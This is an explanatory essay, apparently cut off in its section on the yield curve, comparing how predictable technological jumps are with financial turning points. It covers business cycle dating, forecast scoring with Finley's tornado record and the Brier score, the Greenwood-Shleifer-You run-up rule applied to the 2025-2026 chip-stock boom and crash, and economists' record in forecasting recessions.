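# How predictable technological jumps are, compared with turning points in financial markets

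## What counts as a turning point or a jump, and how forecasts are scored

A turning point, in economics and finance, is the date at which a market or an economy stops rising and starts falling, or the reverse. In technology, a measure of performance, such as the speed of an Atlantic crossing, can jump far above its past trend or begin to improve at a new and lasting pace. Economists have kept a dated list of turning points since 1929, when the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organisation, published its first business cycle dates. Technology has no such official list. The closest equivalent is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, which collected historical jumps to help judge whether artificial intelligence is likely to produce one.

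People have long disputed whether anyone can predict such changes in finance, and more recently in AI. Comparing the two fields requires shared definitions and a way of scoring forecasts that leaves little room for vagueness or luck.

### Peaks, recessions, jumps and breaks

NBER's dating committee places the peak of a business cycle in the month when a range of indicators, including employment, income, spending and industrial production, reaches its highest level before a significant decline. The trough is the month when activity hits a low point and begins a sustained rise. The period from peak to trough is a recession, defined as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee uses judgment in applying this definition, and a very deep decline can qualify even if it is short, as the two-month collapse of early 2020 did. NBER's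 *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* explains why the committee rejects the popular test of two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, which the 2001 recession would have failed.

Stock markets have no generally accepted chronology of rising (bull) and falling (bear) markets, as Kole and van Dijk (2013) point out in *How to Identify and Forecast Bull and Bear Markets?*, so researchers rely on rules. One rule ends a bull market when prices fall by, say, 15% or 20% from the last high. Another, derived from Pagan and Sossounov (2003), *A simple framework for analysing bull and bear markets*, compares each price with those before and after it. In the weekly version, a peak is a price higher than any other within 32 weeks on either side, subject to minimum lengths for each phase.

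The choice of rule can determine whether a forecast is right. Maheu, McCurdy and Song (2010), in *Components of bull and bear markets*, applied both rules to 125 years of American share prices. Both date a trough to December 1987, but the bull market that followed ended in June 1990 under the size rule and in March 2000 under the time rule. A forecast in June 1989 that the bull market had one year left would therefore be right under the size rule and nearly ten years too early under the time rule. Kole and van Dijk found the two rules nearly interchangeable for dating the S&P 500 between 1955 and 2010, so a gap this wide is unusual, but a forecast that does not name its rule can still be ambiguous in this way.

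In technology, a discontinuity, or jump, is a sudden gain on a technical measure well above its past trend. Its size is the number of years that gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate at which the measure grows. The invented series below starts at 100 and gains 2 units a year. In year 5, one version jumps and another has a trend break.

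| Year | Old trend | With a jump | With a trend break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| 5 | 108 | 132 | 112 |
| 6 | 110 | 134 | 118 |
| 7 | 112 | 136 | 124 |
| 8 | 114 | 138 | 130 |
| 9 | 116 | 140 | 136 |
| 10 | 118 | 142 | 142 |
| 11 | 120 | 144 | 148 |

The jump lifts the measure 24 units above its expected value, which is twelve years of progress at the old rate, and afterwards the series goes back to gaining 2 a year. The break puts its series only 4 units above the old line in year 5, but growth has tripled, and from year 11 that series stays ahead of the one with the jump. The break therefore matters more for long-term planning, though the jump would get more news coverage.

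Economic history has examples of each. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) models the crash of 1929 as a one-time change in the level of American economic series, and the period after 1973 as a change in the slope of output. Sometimes both happen at once. When physicists found the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ in 1987, the record temperature for superconduction jumped 140 years ahead of its trend, according to AI Impacts, and the pace of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.

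### Dating with hindsight

A month can only count as the peak once later months have come in lower. NBER's committee waits until it has no doubt and the statistical agencies have made their usual revisions. Since 1980 it has announced six peaks, between 4 and 12 months afterward, and six troughs, between 8 and 21 months afterward. In April 1991 it announced that a recession had begun the previous July, but that recession had already ended in March. The 2020 recession had also ended before the committee announced its start. In August 2026 the latest recession on NBER's list was still the one of February to April 2020, but given these lags, there may have been a peak earlier in 2026 that the committee had not yet announced.

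For share prices, the delay in confirming a turning point depends on the rule. Under the 32-week version, confirming a peak takes more than seven months, and Maheu and colleagues object that rules of this type generally identify turning points several observations late. They prefer a statistical model that updates the probability of each market state as new data arrive. Their model detected the move into a bear market in early October 2008, a year after prices had peaked.

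Trend breaks are harder still because they begin small. If every figure in the table could be wrong by 5 units either way, the jump of 24 would still stand out in year 5. The break would be only 4 units that year, too small to distinguish from error, and would not exceed the combined error on both lines until year 7, when the gap reaches 12. The time between a break and the point at which the data can show it is called the detection lag, and it is longer for smaller breaks. In a study of Canadian productivity, van Norden investigated how large a change in trend must be for statistical tests to detect it.

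Finding a break and dating it are also separate problems. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists tests for a break of unknown timing and methods for estimating that timing as separate innovations. The estimated date is uncertain, and Eo and Morley (2015) work on confidence intervals for it, meaning the range of dates the data allow. Historians of technology use cruder conventions. In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers generally accept a new, faster growth mode only at its third data point, which is sensible because one surprising result does not make a trend.

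If the data can only place a break within a range of months or years, a forecast for one particular month is more precise than the data used to score it. A forecast with no date, such as "Shares are due a crash", can never be proved wrong. "The S&P 500 will fall at least 20% from its high before the end of 2027" gives a size and a deadline, so anyone can check it in January 2028.

### Whether, when and how large

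A forecast of a break can answer up to three questions, and success on one says little about the others.

Whether an event will happen is often the easiest part to forecast. According to NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions*, American expansions between 1945 and 2020 lasted 64.2 months on average, and the longest lasted 128. The forecast "a recession will start within eleven years" would therefore have come true if made in any month of those expansions, but it would have been useless for making decisions.

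In markets, at least, making money from a forecast depends on getting the timing right. A forecaster who warned in 2005 of a recession in 2006 was right that one was coming but too early, since the business cycle didn't peak until December 2007. An investor who sold everything on that advice missed a long stretch of rising prices.

Predicting the size of a change is also separate from predicting its date. The recession of 2001 lasted 8 months, the one that began after December 2007 lasted 18, and the one in 2020 lasted only 2 but was extremely deep. A forecaster who knew all three starting dates in advance would still not have known which recession would be catastrophic. In technology, the size of a jump is the number of years of progress that arrive at once, and the size of a trend break is the new rate of growth. A forecaster could foresee a break but expect the growth rate to double when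 it actually rises tenfold.

### Hits, false alarms and base rates

The base rate is how often an event happens in a defined group of comparable cases. It is the first thing to know about any forecast, and it depends heavily on the group. In the NBER table, the American economy spent about 45% of the time between 1854 and 1919 in recession, but about 14% between 1945 and 2020. A forecaster in 1946 who relied on the earlier period would have greatly overestimated how much time the economy would spend in recession.

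Why the base rate matters became clear in a quarrel over tornadoes. In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in which he forecast twice a day, for 18 districts, whether conditions favoured tornadoes. The pooled results, as CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* gives them, look like this:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
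| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out a "serious fallacy" (quoted in Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Percentage correct is therefore a bad measure for rare events, and the table offers better ones. The hit rate is the share of events that were forecast before they happened, here 28 of 51, or 55%. A false alarm is a forecast event that did not happen, and Finley had 72 of them. A verification guide from CAWCR, the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research, distinguishes two ways of turning that count into a percentage, which people often confuse. Finley's false alarms were 72% of all his alarms, but only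 2.6% of the occasions when no event occurred. Both figures are correct, but the second usually makes the forecaster look better. The hit rate alone is also a poor measure, because anyone can reach 100% by forecasting the event every day.

Finley's forecasts showed skill, even though their percentage correct was lower than that of a rule that never forecasts a tornado. His 100 alarms caught 28 tornadoes, while Gilbert calculated that 100 alarms placed at random would have caught about two.

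### The Brier score and the baseline

Finley's forecasts were yes or no. Most serious forecasts now come as probabilities, and the usual way to score them comes from another weather forecaster. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed averaging the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. In its present form, for N forecasts, with p as the probability and o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

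Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added up both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his own figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large.)

Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, raising a forecast to sound bold or lowering it to sound safe makes the expected score worse. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on what the forecaster states, and it is smallest when p equals q.

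Take ten years with one recession in them.

| Forecast | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% every year | (1² + 9 × 0²) / 10 | 0.10 |
| 10% every year | (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) / 10 | 0.09 |
| 50% in the recession year and one other, 0% in the rest | (0.5² + 0.5² + 8 × 0²) / 10 | 0.05 |

The forecaster who denied that a recession was possible scores 0.10 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, which is worse than the 0.09 for repeating the base rate. According to CAWCR's guide, the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any skill. A score therefore means little until it is compared with that of a baseline forecast, a simple rule that a forecaster should beat. For recessions the base rate will do, and the third forecaster's error is 44% lower than the base rate's. For a technology trend the natural baseline is "the trend continues" or, for costs, a random walk with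 drift (a steady average step plus a random shock each period). Such baselines do well in almost every period but miss every break, so a forecaster of breaks has to make up, in a few periods, for the accuracy lost to false alarms in all the others.

Forecasting 10% every year is also perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish one year from another. Calibration means that events given a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time, events given 50% happen about half the time, and so on. Brier checked a series of 85 rain forecasts this way. Rain fell on 7% of the occasions when the forecasters put its chance below 20%, and on only half of those when they put it at 80% or more. These forecasters had the opposite problem, because they could tell wet days from dry ones but were far too confident when they gave rain a high probability.

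A squared-error score doesn't account for whether a missed event does more harm than a false alarm. When a miss does far more harm, issuing too many warnings may be the right policy, so a warning system can be useful even if it scores badly. CAWCR gives the example of fog at airports.

### Why a few rare events prove little

The 0.05 in the table could be luck rather than skill. Suppose someone who knows nothing picks two of the ten years at random, gives each a 50% chance of recession, and gives the other eight 0%. One time in five, the recession falls in one of the chosen years and the score is 0.05. Otherwise it is 0.15. Out of a hundred such people, about twenty will beat the baseline by a wide margin, and they are the ones who get media attention. Luck would be a poor explanation if the same person scored 0.05 in three separate decades, since the odds of doing that by guessing are below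 1 in 100.

A serious test needs more than three events. CAWCR's guide warns that skill scores are unstable on small samples and that rarer events need larger samples. At the postwar rate of one recession every 74.5 months, it would take about 186 years to observe thirty American recessions.

The usual solution is to pool many countries, industries or technologies and treat each as another draw. But if the event happens more often in some cases than in others, a forecaster can look skilful just by knowing which cases are riskier, without distinguishing bad years from good ones.

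## Stock-price run-ups: 40 industries since 1928, and AI shares in 2026

One large study of market crashes uses the pooling approach, treating each American industry whose shares soared after 1928 as a separate case. Three economists wrote it to answer a challenge from Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize in 2013 for research on how markets set prices. Their rule for spotting a dangerous rise can also help judge the boom in AI and chip shares, which turned into a steep fall in the second half of 2026.

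### Fama's challenge

Fama told the podcast *Planet Money* in 2013 that the word "bubble" "drives me nuts", in a clip that Guo (2026) replayed on NPR, and he challenged other economists to predict the next one. In his Nobel lecture he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". The 2000 peak is easy to see on a chart now, but Fama wants a rule that would have found it beforehand. In 2016 he said that every statistical attempt so far had failed.

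His doubt rests on the idea of an efficient market, in which share prices already reflect what investors know. If all investors become sure that a share now priced at $100 will cost $60 in a year, owners sell at once to avoid the loss. The price drops until a buyer can again expect an ordinary return, which at 5% a year means a price of about $57. The crash happens today, so anyone who still forecasts a fall over the coming year is wrong. Finley's tornado forecasts didn't have this problem, because they had no effect on the tornadoes.

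A market can be efficient even when investors know it might crash. Suppose everyone thinks a $100 share is equally likely to fall to $60 or rise to $150. The average outcome is $105, which is 5% above today's price, so $100 is fair even though everyone knows there is an even chance of losing 40%. A steep rise could therefore make a crash much more likely without lowering average later returns, and investors could expect to profit from selling only if those returns were low.

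### The run-up rule and what followed

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) measured both the average returns and the crashes. They sorted American listed companies into 48 industries, kept those with at least ten firms, and used monthly returns from 1926 to 2014. They counted a run-up when an industry's shares returned at least 100% over two years, beat the market by at least 100 percentage points over the same period, and returned at least 50% over five years. The last condition excluded industries that were only recovering from a collapse. They dated each run-up to the end of the first month in which the industry met all the conditions, and did not count another in that industry for two years.

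The study defines a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the two years after the signal. Because of the time limit, a forecaster who called a bubble in 1996 would get no credit for a crash in 2000.

The rule yields 40 run-ups between 1928 and 2012, of which 21 crashed and 19 did not. Those that crashed include car makers and utilities before the crash of 1929, computer software in 1999 and coal in June 2008. In 17 of the 21 crashes, the industry lost at least 20% in a single month. One that did not crash was health care, whose shares doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years. Histories of bubbles tend to leave such cases out, which makes steep rises look more dangerous than they are.

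Fama was right about average returns. The 40 industries gained 7% on average in the year after the signal and 0% over two years, and the whole market also returned 0% over those two years. But an American industry is much more likely to crash after a steep rise than in a randomly chosen two-year period, when the chance is 14%. The larger the rise, the more likely a crash is.

| Two-year gain, both outright and relative to the market | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Run-ups abroad | Share that crashed |
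|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two-year period | – | 14% | – | 24% |
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| At least 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| At least 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

Greenwood and colleagues found that, among equally volatile industries, those that had just had a run-up were far more likely to crash. The higher crash risk therefore doesn't arise only because volatile industries both rise and fall a lot. A run-up did not raise the chance of a further boom. After a 100% run-up, only 18% of American industries went on to beat the risk-free return by 40% or more over two years.

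A forecaster who gave each of the 40 industries the base rate of 14% would have a Brier score of 0.40, while one who gave each 53% would score 0.25. That is a large improvement, but answering 50% every time would score about the same. The 53% also comes from the same 40 cases it is tested on here, so the true skill is probably somewhat lower.

The rule gives a fair idea of how bad a crash will be, if one comes, but very little idea of when it will start. In the 21 crashes, prices fell by an average of 60% from the peak, ranging from 44% for tobacco in the early 1960s to 75% for electronic equipment after 1999. On average, the crashing industries kept rising for six months after the signal and gained another 30%. Four of them peaked in the signal month itself, while computer hardware kept rising for 17 months.

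### Selling at the first signal

Would an investor have done well by selling as soon as the rule was met? The answer depends on where the money went next.

| Average return after the signal | 21 that crashed | 19 that did not | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | −5% | +21% | +7% |
| After two years | −42% | +46% | 0% |
| After two years, relative to the market | −29% | +31% | 0% |
| After two years, relative to cash earning safe interest | −53% | +37% | −10% |

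Suppose the investor owned $100 of shares in each of the study's 40 industries at its signal, sold them all, and kept the money in cash at safe interest for two years. The 21 sales before crashes would have left the investor $1,113 better off than holding the shares. The other 19 would have cost $704, mostly in missed gains. Software shares, for example, rose 128% in the two years after August 1978. Overall, selling would have beaten holding by $409 on $4,000, or about 10% over two years.

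But the results are so scattered that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. (Its t-statistic is −0.89, and researchers usually look for about 2 in either direction.) If the investor had moved the money into the rest of the stock market instead, the avoided losses would have been $605 and the missed gains $595, for a profit of $10. Other shares offered little protection because industries tend to have run-ups when the whole market is high. In the 21 crash cases, the market itself lost 13% on average over the two years.

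One year after the signal, investors who had sold were behind on average, by 3% if they had moved into cash and 5% if they had moved into the market. Seven of the 21 industries that later crashed were still above their signal price at that point. An investor who sold $100 of computer hardware shares in March 1999 would have seen them rise to $213 by August 2000 before they fell to $68 by March 2001.

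If a price gains a fraction g after the signal and then falls by a fraction d from its peak, each dollar held from the signal becomes (1 + g)(1 − d). The price is back at its signal level when d equals g/(1 + g). After the average further gain of 30%, a fall of 23% is enough for selling at the signal to match holding. After a gain of 100%, it takes a fall of 50%.

An investor who correctly predicted in December 1979 that precious-metals shares would crash could still have lost money betting on it. The shares rose another 108% over nine months, then fell 48%, which meets the definition of a crash. At the bottom they were still about 8% above their December 1979 price. A short seller, who borrows shares and sells them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, would have owed more than twice the original sale price at the peak and still had a loss after the crash.

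This is also the weak point in the efficient-market argument. The price reflects the forecast only if people with enough money act on it, and they can go broke before the crash. Greenwood and colleagues call betting against bubbles risky, especially with borrowed money.

The forecast is more useful to people who don't need to trade on it. Greenwood points out in his slides on *Bubbles for Fama* that a regulator or central bank may care about the higher chance of a crash for its own sake. If an industry has a 53% chance of a severe fall, compared with the normal 14%, a bank supervisor can ask lenders how they would cope, and the exact month of the fall hardly matters.

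### What set the crashes apart

Fama's claim about steep rises concerns only past prices, which economists often separate from other public information, such as company accounts and new share sales. Greenwood and colleagues therefore asked whether anything else that investors could see at the signal date separated the 21 crashes from the other 19 cases. Greenwood told Guo that they had hoped to find "some amazing marker of a bubble", but they found only modest differences.

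| At the signal date | 21 that crashed | 19 that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Change in volatility rank over the past year | +9 points | −3 points |
| Firms that had issued new shares in the past year | 34% | 22% |
| Extra return of the industry's newer firms | +5 points | −2 points |
| Acceleration | 123 points | 91 points |
| Price-earnings ratio of the whole market | 25 | 19 |
| Share turnover rank | 67 | 70 |

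Volatility is how much a firm's share price swings from day to day, ranked from 0 to 100 against all other firms. A firm counts as an issuer if it listed that year or increased its number of shares by at least 5%, as managers may do when they think the shares are overpriced. Acceleration is the two-year gain minus the first year's gain, so it is high when most of the rise is recent. The price-earnings ratio is the version popularised by the economist Robert Shiller, which divides prices by average earnings over ten years.

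Turnover was just as high in the run-ups that lasted as in those that didn't, which is surprising because heavy trading is part of most stories about bubbles. Sales growth, the study's measure of how well the underlying businesses were doing, surprisingly didn't help distinguish them either, because nearly all of these industries were growing fast.

None of these features predicts with much confidence whether a particular industry will crash. The gap in share issuance between the two groups is 12 points, but the typical spread within each group is 14 to 18 points, so many industries that crashed had issued less than some that didn't crash. Some of the 11 features tested could also look predictive by chance, since a purely random feature has a 5% chance of passing the usual test. Under the strictest correction for this, only acceleration held up in the American data. Under a looser correction,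 which accepts that about a tenth of the findings may be false, six features held up: acceleration, rising volatility, newer firms outperforming, issuance, the market's price-earnings ratio and a low ratio of book value to share price.

They also tried selling only when a run-up had one of these features. This hardly ever beat holding on over one year, but over two years or more it did, by more than chance would explain. However, the thresholds for selling came from the average values in the crash group, which no investor at the time could have known. The abstract of the 2017 working paper by Greenwood and colleagues reported profits of 10 percentage points or more over two years. The journal version, published a year later, is the safer guide. It moved the trading results to an online appendix, and its conclusion says the paper is about predicting crashes, not making money from them.

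### Forty cases, about eight booms

"Bubbles for Fama" says its evidence should be taken "with a grain of salt", mainly because the cases are few and far from independent. The 21 American crashes fall into about eight booms. Four of the industries had their signals in 1928 and 1929, and five in 1999 and 2000. The crashes in electronic equipment and measuring equipment in 2000, for example, did not have separate causes. The non-crashes are bunched too, with six of the 19 between November 1965 and November 1967. Even if all the cases were independent, 12 crashes out of 15 at the 150% threshold would be consistent with a true crash rate between about 52% and 96%. Clustering makes the range wider.

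The best available check was to apply the same rule outside the United States, where it identified 107 run-ups in 31 countries between 1987 and 2012. Of these, 53 crashed. Average returns over the two years after a run-up again matched the local market's. The sectors that crashed gained another 38% after the signal before peaking about four months later. Volatility, acceleration, the market's price-earnings ratio and the ratio of book value to price all passed the strictest test in this larger sample, but the evidence for share issuance was weaker than in the United States.

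The data from other countries are only a partial check, because the same booms crossed borders. The dot-com boom accounts for signals in ten of the countries. Even within that boom, the timing varied considerably. The German signal came in March 1998, 23 months before the peak, and the Swiss one came in the peak month. The 53% figure therefore looks reasonably reliable as a rough one in two. The 80% figure is less reliable, because the same threshold produced 67% abroad.

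### Chip shares meet the rule

The study's data end in 2014, so the AI boom is a new test of its criteria. In December 2025 Pat Tschosik of Ned Davis Research, an American market research firm, applied them to the S&P 500. The technology sector did not meet them, since its largest two-year lead over the index was 69 percentage points. Semiconductor shares did, according to *Chip Stocks Are In a Bubble. Here's More Good News* (Rivas, 2025, Barron's). On 30 October 2025, 29 individual companies also met them. Tschosik considered 18 of these AI-related, according to Sherwood News' *Chip stocks are in a bubble, at least by this definition*. Together the 29 made up 17.9% of the index's value, compared with a record 31.5% for the companies that met the criteria in March 2000.

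Based on the historical record alone, chip shares had about an even chance of falling 40% within two years. They may have first met the criteria some months before the note, so the two-year window closes in December 2027 at the latest. Tschosik stressed that the criteria can't date a peak, and thought it was too early to call one.

Many others were worried by then. In July 2025 S&P Global quoted an analyst, Richey, who saw signs that the bubble in shares could burst soon. In September Fortune (2025) reported warnings that the market's dependence on a few very large companies, especially Nvidia, resembled past bubbles. In October the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said the risk of a sharp correction had increased. The same week, the head of the International Monetary Fund, Kristalina Georgieva, compared valuations with those of the internet boom.

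The PHLX Semiconductor Index, the usual benchmark for chip shares, kept rising after closing 2025 at 7,083 and reached a record of 14,635 on 22 June 2026, a gain of 107% in under six months. That delay is almost exactly the study's average, but the gain is more than three times the average of 30%. Among the 21 American crash cases, only precious metals and computer hardware rose that much after their signals.

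By then, some of the features that had gone with crashes were visible. A price that doubles in six months is clearly accelerating. The market's price-earnings ratio was 41 in August, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026), against an average of 25 in the study's crash cases and a high of 44 in December 1999. SpaceX, now an AI company as well as a rocket maker, also issued new shares when it went public on 12 June at $2.2 trillion, the largest debut ever. But the study counted how many firms were issuing shares, and one listing is little evidence of that.

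So many people had been issuing warnings for a year that some were bound to come near a peak. In one of the last before chip shares peaked, on 27 May, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, used the word "exuberance" and named 1972, 1986, 2000 and 2007 as comparable years. On 12 June Fortune (2026) quoted the fund manager Owen Lamont, who noted that expected long-term earnings growth for the S&P 500 had passed its peak of 2000. Chip shares peaked ten days later. But both men were talking about the market in general, and the Nasdaq Composite, a much broader index, didn't peak until October.

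Statistical tests for explosive growth gave mixed results. They use a model in which each price equals the previous price times a factor ρ, plus a random shock. When ρ is 1, the price is a random walk, and when it is above 1, each gain tends to lead to a larger one. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026), published in April, dates the start of a bubble in the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to September 2025 and one in the memory maker Micron to October 2025, and classes both as still under way. It finds none in the Nasdaq index. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) also reports no explosive episode in the Nasdaq between 2020 and 2025, although an earlier paper had found one with the same procedure. The difference between chips and the wider market fits what happened next rather well. But these tests date the start of a bubble that is under way without predicting its end, and one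 that began in September 2025 could have ended in any later month.

### The fall of autumn 2026

Chip shares lost 20.6% in July and then partly recovered. From 7 October the PHLX Semiconductor Index fell for eight straight trading days, losing 15.7%, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). On 5 November it dropped 12.25% in one day. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% that day, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centres.

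Even odder swings followed. The index fell 10.73% on 20 November, then jumped 14.03% the next trading day, when Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Ehsan (2026) calculated in *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* that the index gave back about 64% of that gain a day later. Only two other reversals since 1994 had been as sharp. Fama's supporters can fairly say that prices moved on news that nobody could have forecast the year before. It is harder to explain why one man's reinstatement should raise the value of an entire industry by 14% on Monday but only about 5% by Tuesday night.

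Most of the closing levels below come from Ehsan's reports. The figure for 20 November follows from the daily changes he gives.

| Close | PHLX Semiconductor Index | Against the June record | Against the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7,083 | – | – |
| 22 June 2026 | 14,635 | record | +107% |
| 6 October | 13,218 | −10% | +87% |
| 30 October | 10,689 | −27% | +51% |
| 20 November | 8,409 | −43% | +19% |
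| 30 November | 9,439 | −36% | +33% |
| 4 December | 9,362 | −36% | +32% |

The index lost 25.26% over October and November together. It had not fallen more than 10% in two consecutive months since 2008 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*).

This already counts as a crash on daily closes, because on 20 November the index was 42.5% below its record. But Greenwood and colleagues used monthly returns, and at the end of November the fall was at most 35.5%, short of their 40% threshold. The PHLX index also covers only selected chip companies, while they included every listed firm in an industry. As with the rules for dating bull markets, the choice of measure decides whether a December 2025 forecast of a 40% fall within two years has already come true. The daily and monthly measures may soon agree, because a 40% fall from the June record means a level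 of about 8,781, which is 6.2% below the close of 4 December. The index lost 6.4% that day after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had hardly grown in two months, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*.

An investor who sold chip shares at the end of 2025 because of the rule has not yet benefited from the crash. Even at its lowest close since the peak, on 20 November, the index was 19% above its level at the time of the sale. The index had gained 107% by its peak, so it would have to fall 52% from the peak to return to its level at the sale. That would require a further 24% fall from its level on 4 December. The study's comparison covers two years, so the sale could still prove right by the end of 2027.

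## Recessions and banking crises: what forecasters and warning indicators caught

Professional economists have missed nearly every recession a year ahead, even though recessions look easier to predict than crashes in share prices. Economies change more slowly than markets, and forecasting a fall in output doesn't make it happen immediately, as forecasting a fall in share prices can. The economists' record is easy to check because they publish growth forecasts for dozens of countries every month. Indicators that track interest rates or borrowing have done better, but each has also given false alarms.

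### 153 recessions

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared growth forecasts with actual growth in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. Their private-sector forecasts were averages from Consensus Economics' monthly survey of forecasters. They counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which is cruder than NBER's method and leaves out the mild American recession of 2001. They found 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, a base rate of 12%.

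| Date of the forecast | Recessions caught | Recessions missed | False alarms | Correct "no recession" | Hit rate | Alarms that came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 148 | 8 | 1,145 | 3% | 38% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 139 | 18 | 1,135 | 9% | 44% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 69 | 27 | 1,126 | 55% | 76% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 35 | 33 | 1,120 | 77% | 78% |

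The April forecasts for the following year were right 88.1% of the time. Someone who never forecast a recession would have been right 88.3% of the time, so the economists fell into the same trap as Sergeant Finley with his tornadoes. Their few alarms did mean something, since 38% came true against a base rate of 12%, but they raised only 13 of them. Even with less than three months of the year left, they missed almost a quarter of the recessions. (Many of the misses and false alarms at that stage may be close calls. An and colleagues note that a false alarm often meant a forecast just below zero and a result just above it.)

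Forecasters did see that something was wrong, and between October and the following April they cut their forecasts in 147 of the 153 cases, but not by nearly enough. Growth in the recession years was 5.9 percentage points lower than forecast the previous April, and 2 points lower than forecast in April of the year itself. In January 2008, for example, the average forecast for American growth in 2009 was about 3%, but the economy shrank by 2.8% that year.

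The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better. It missed 147 of the 153 recessions in its April forecasts the year before they began, and 40 in its October forecasts during the recession year. Its errors had a correlation above 0.9 with those of the other forecasters, so checking one set of forecasts against the other gives little extra protection.

As with the stock-market run-ups, the cases are less independent than their number suggests, because 40 of the 153 recessions happened in 2009. Forecasters predicted none of the 70 recessions before 2008 by April of the preceding year. The five they did predict that early all came later, when the financial crisis had made everyone more alert.

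The table is a little unfair to the forecasters, because a growth forecast is a single central estimate, and an economist who sees a 30% chance of recession will usually still forecast growth. *If a Recession Shows Up in 2020, Who Will Have Predicted It?*, a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, shows the difference with a Wall Street Journal survey from February 2019. No respondent forecast negative growth for 2019 and only a couple did for 2020, yet most of those who dated the next recession put it in 2020. Most of the dates were therefore right about the recession that began in February 2020, even though nearly all the growth forecasts missed it. None of the respondents can have had a pandemic in mind.

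### Why forecasters miss them

An and colleagues discuss three kinds of explanation without choosing between them. Forecasters may lack the information, have reasons not to use it, or respond to it too slowly.

Unforeseeable shocks do not seem to explain the missed recessions, since forecasts followed nearly the same path when recessions that came after a currency or debt crisis were excluded. Another possible explanation is that economic models always pull their forecasts back towards normal growth. That would make forecasters miss strong years too, and they did. In 175 booms, defined as years when a country's growth was more than one standard deviation above its average, forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low in December of the boom year.

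Forecasters miss booms as well as recessions, and concern for reputation alone doesn't explain both. Wrongly predicting a recession may damage an economist's reputation more than missing one along with everybody else, but that gives forecasters no reason to avoid predicting booms. An and colleagues therefore lean somewhat towards missing information over missing incentives as the explanation. The question remains open, because a general wish to stay close to the crowd would produce both errors.

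The economist William Nordhaus suggested in 1987 that people absorb news gradually. If forecasters absorbed all news at once, one revision would not help predict the next. But each point they cut between October and April was followed on average by a further cut between April and October, of 0.35 points for private forecasters and 0.21 for the IMF. In recession years, the private forecasters' figure dropped to about 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Forecasters were therefore slow to absorb news mainly in ordinary years. Their large cuts in recession years look more like a response to news that arrived late, but the test covers only revisions after October of the previous year, so it can't show whether they missed earlier signs.

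### The recession that did not come

Late in 2022, economists made the opposite mistake, forecasting a recession that did not come. In one poll, 85% of them predicted an American recession in 2023, according to Cowen's *How Were So Many Economists So Wrong About the Recession?*. Two months earlier, another forecast had put the probability at 100%. By late 2023, both inflation and unemployment were improving.

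The 100% recession forecast had a Brier score of 1, while repeating the postwar base rate of 14% would have scored 0.02 (lower is better). A correct recession forecast can sometimes prevent the recession if the central bank responds by cutting interest rates, but that doesn't explain why no recession came in 2023, because the US Federal Reserve didn't start cutting until 2024.

The episode doesn't fit well with the theory that forecasters are afraid to predict recessions. In 2022 most of them were willing to predict one, perhaps because so many others were doing the same. An indicator with a much better record than their own had helped persuade them.

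### The yield curve

The yield curve shows the yields, or annual returns, on government bonds that run for different lengths of time. Investors normally earn more for lending for ten years than for three months. When they earn less, the curve is inverted. If ten-year bonds yield 4% and three-month bills yield 5%, the term spread (the long rate minus the short rate) is −1 percentage point.

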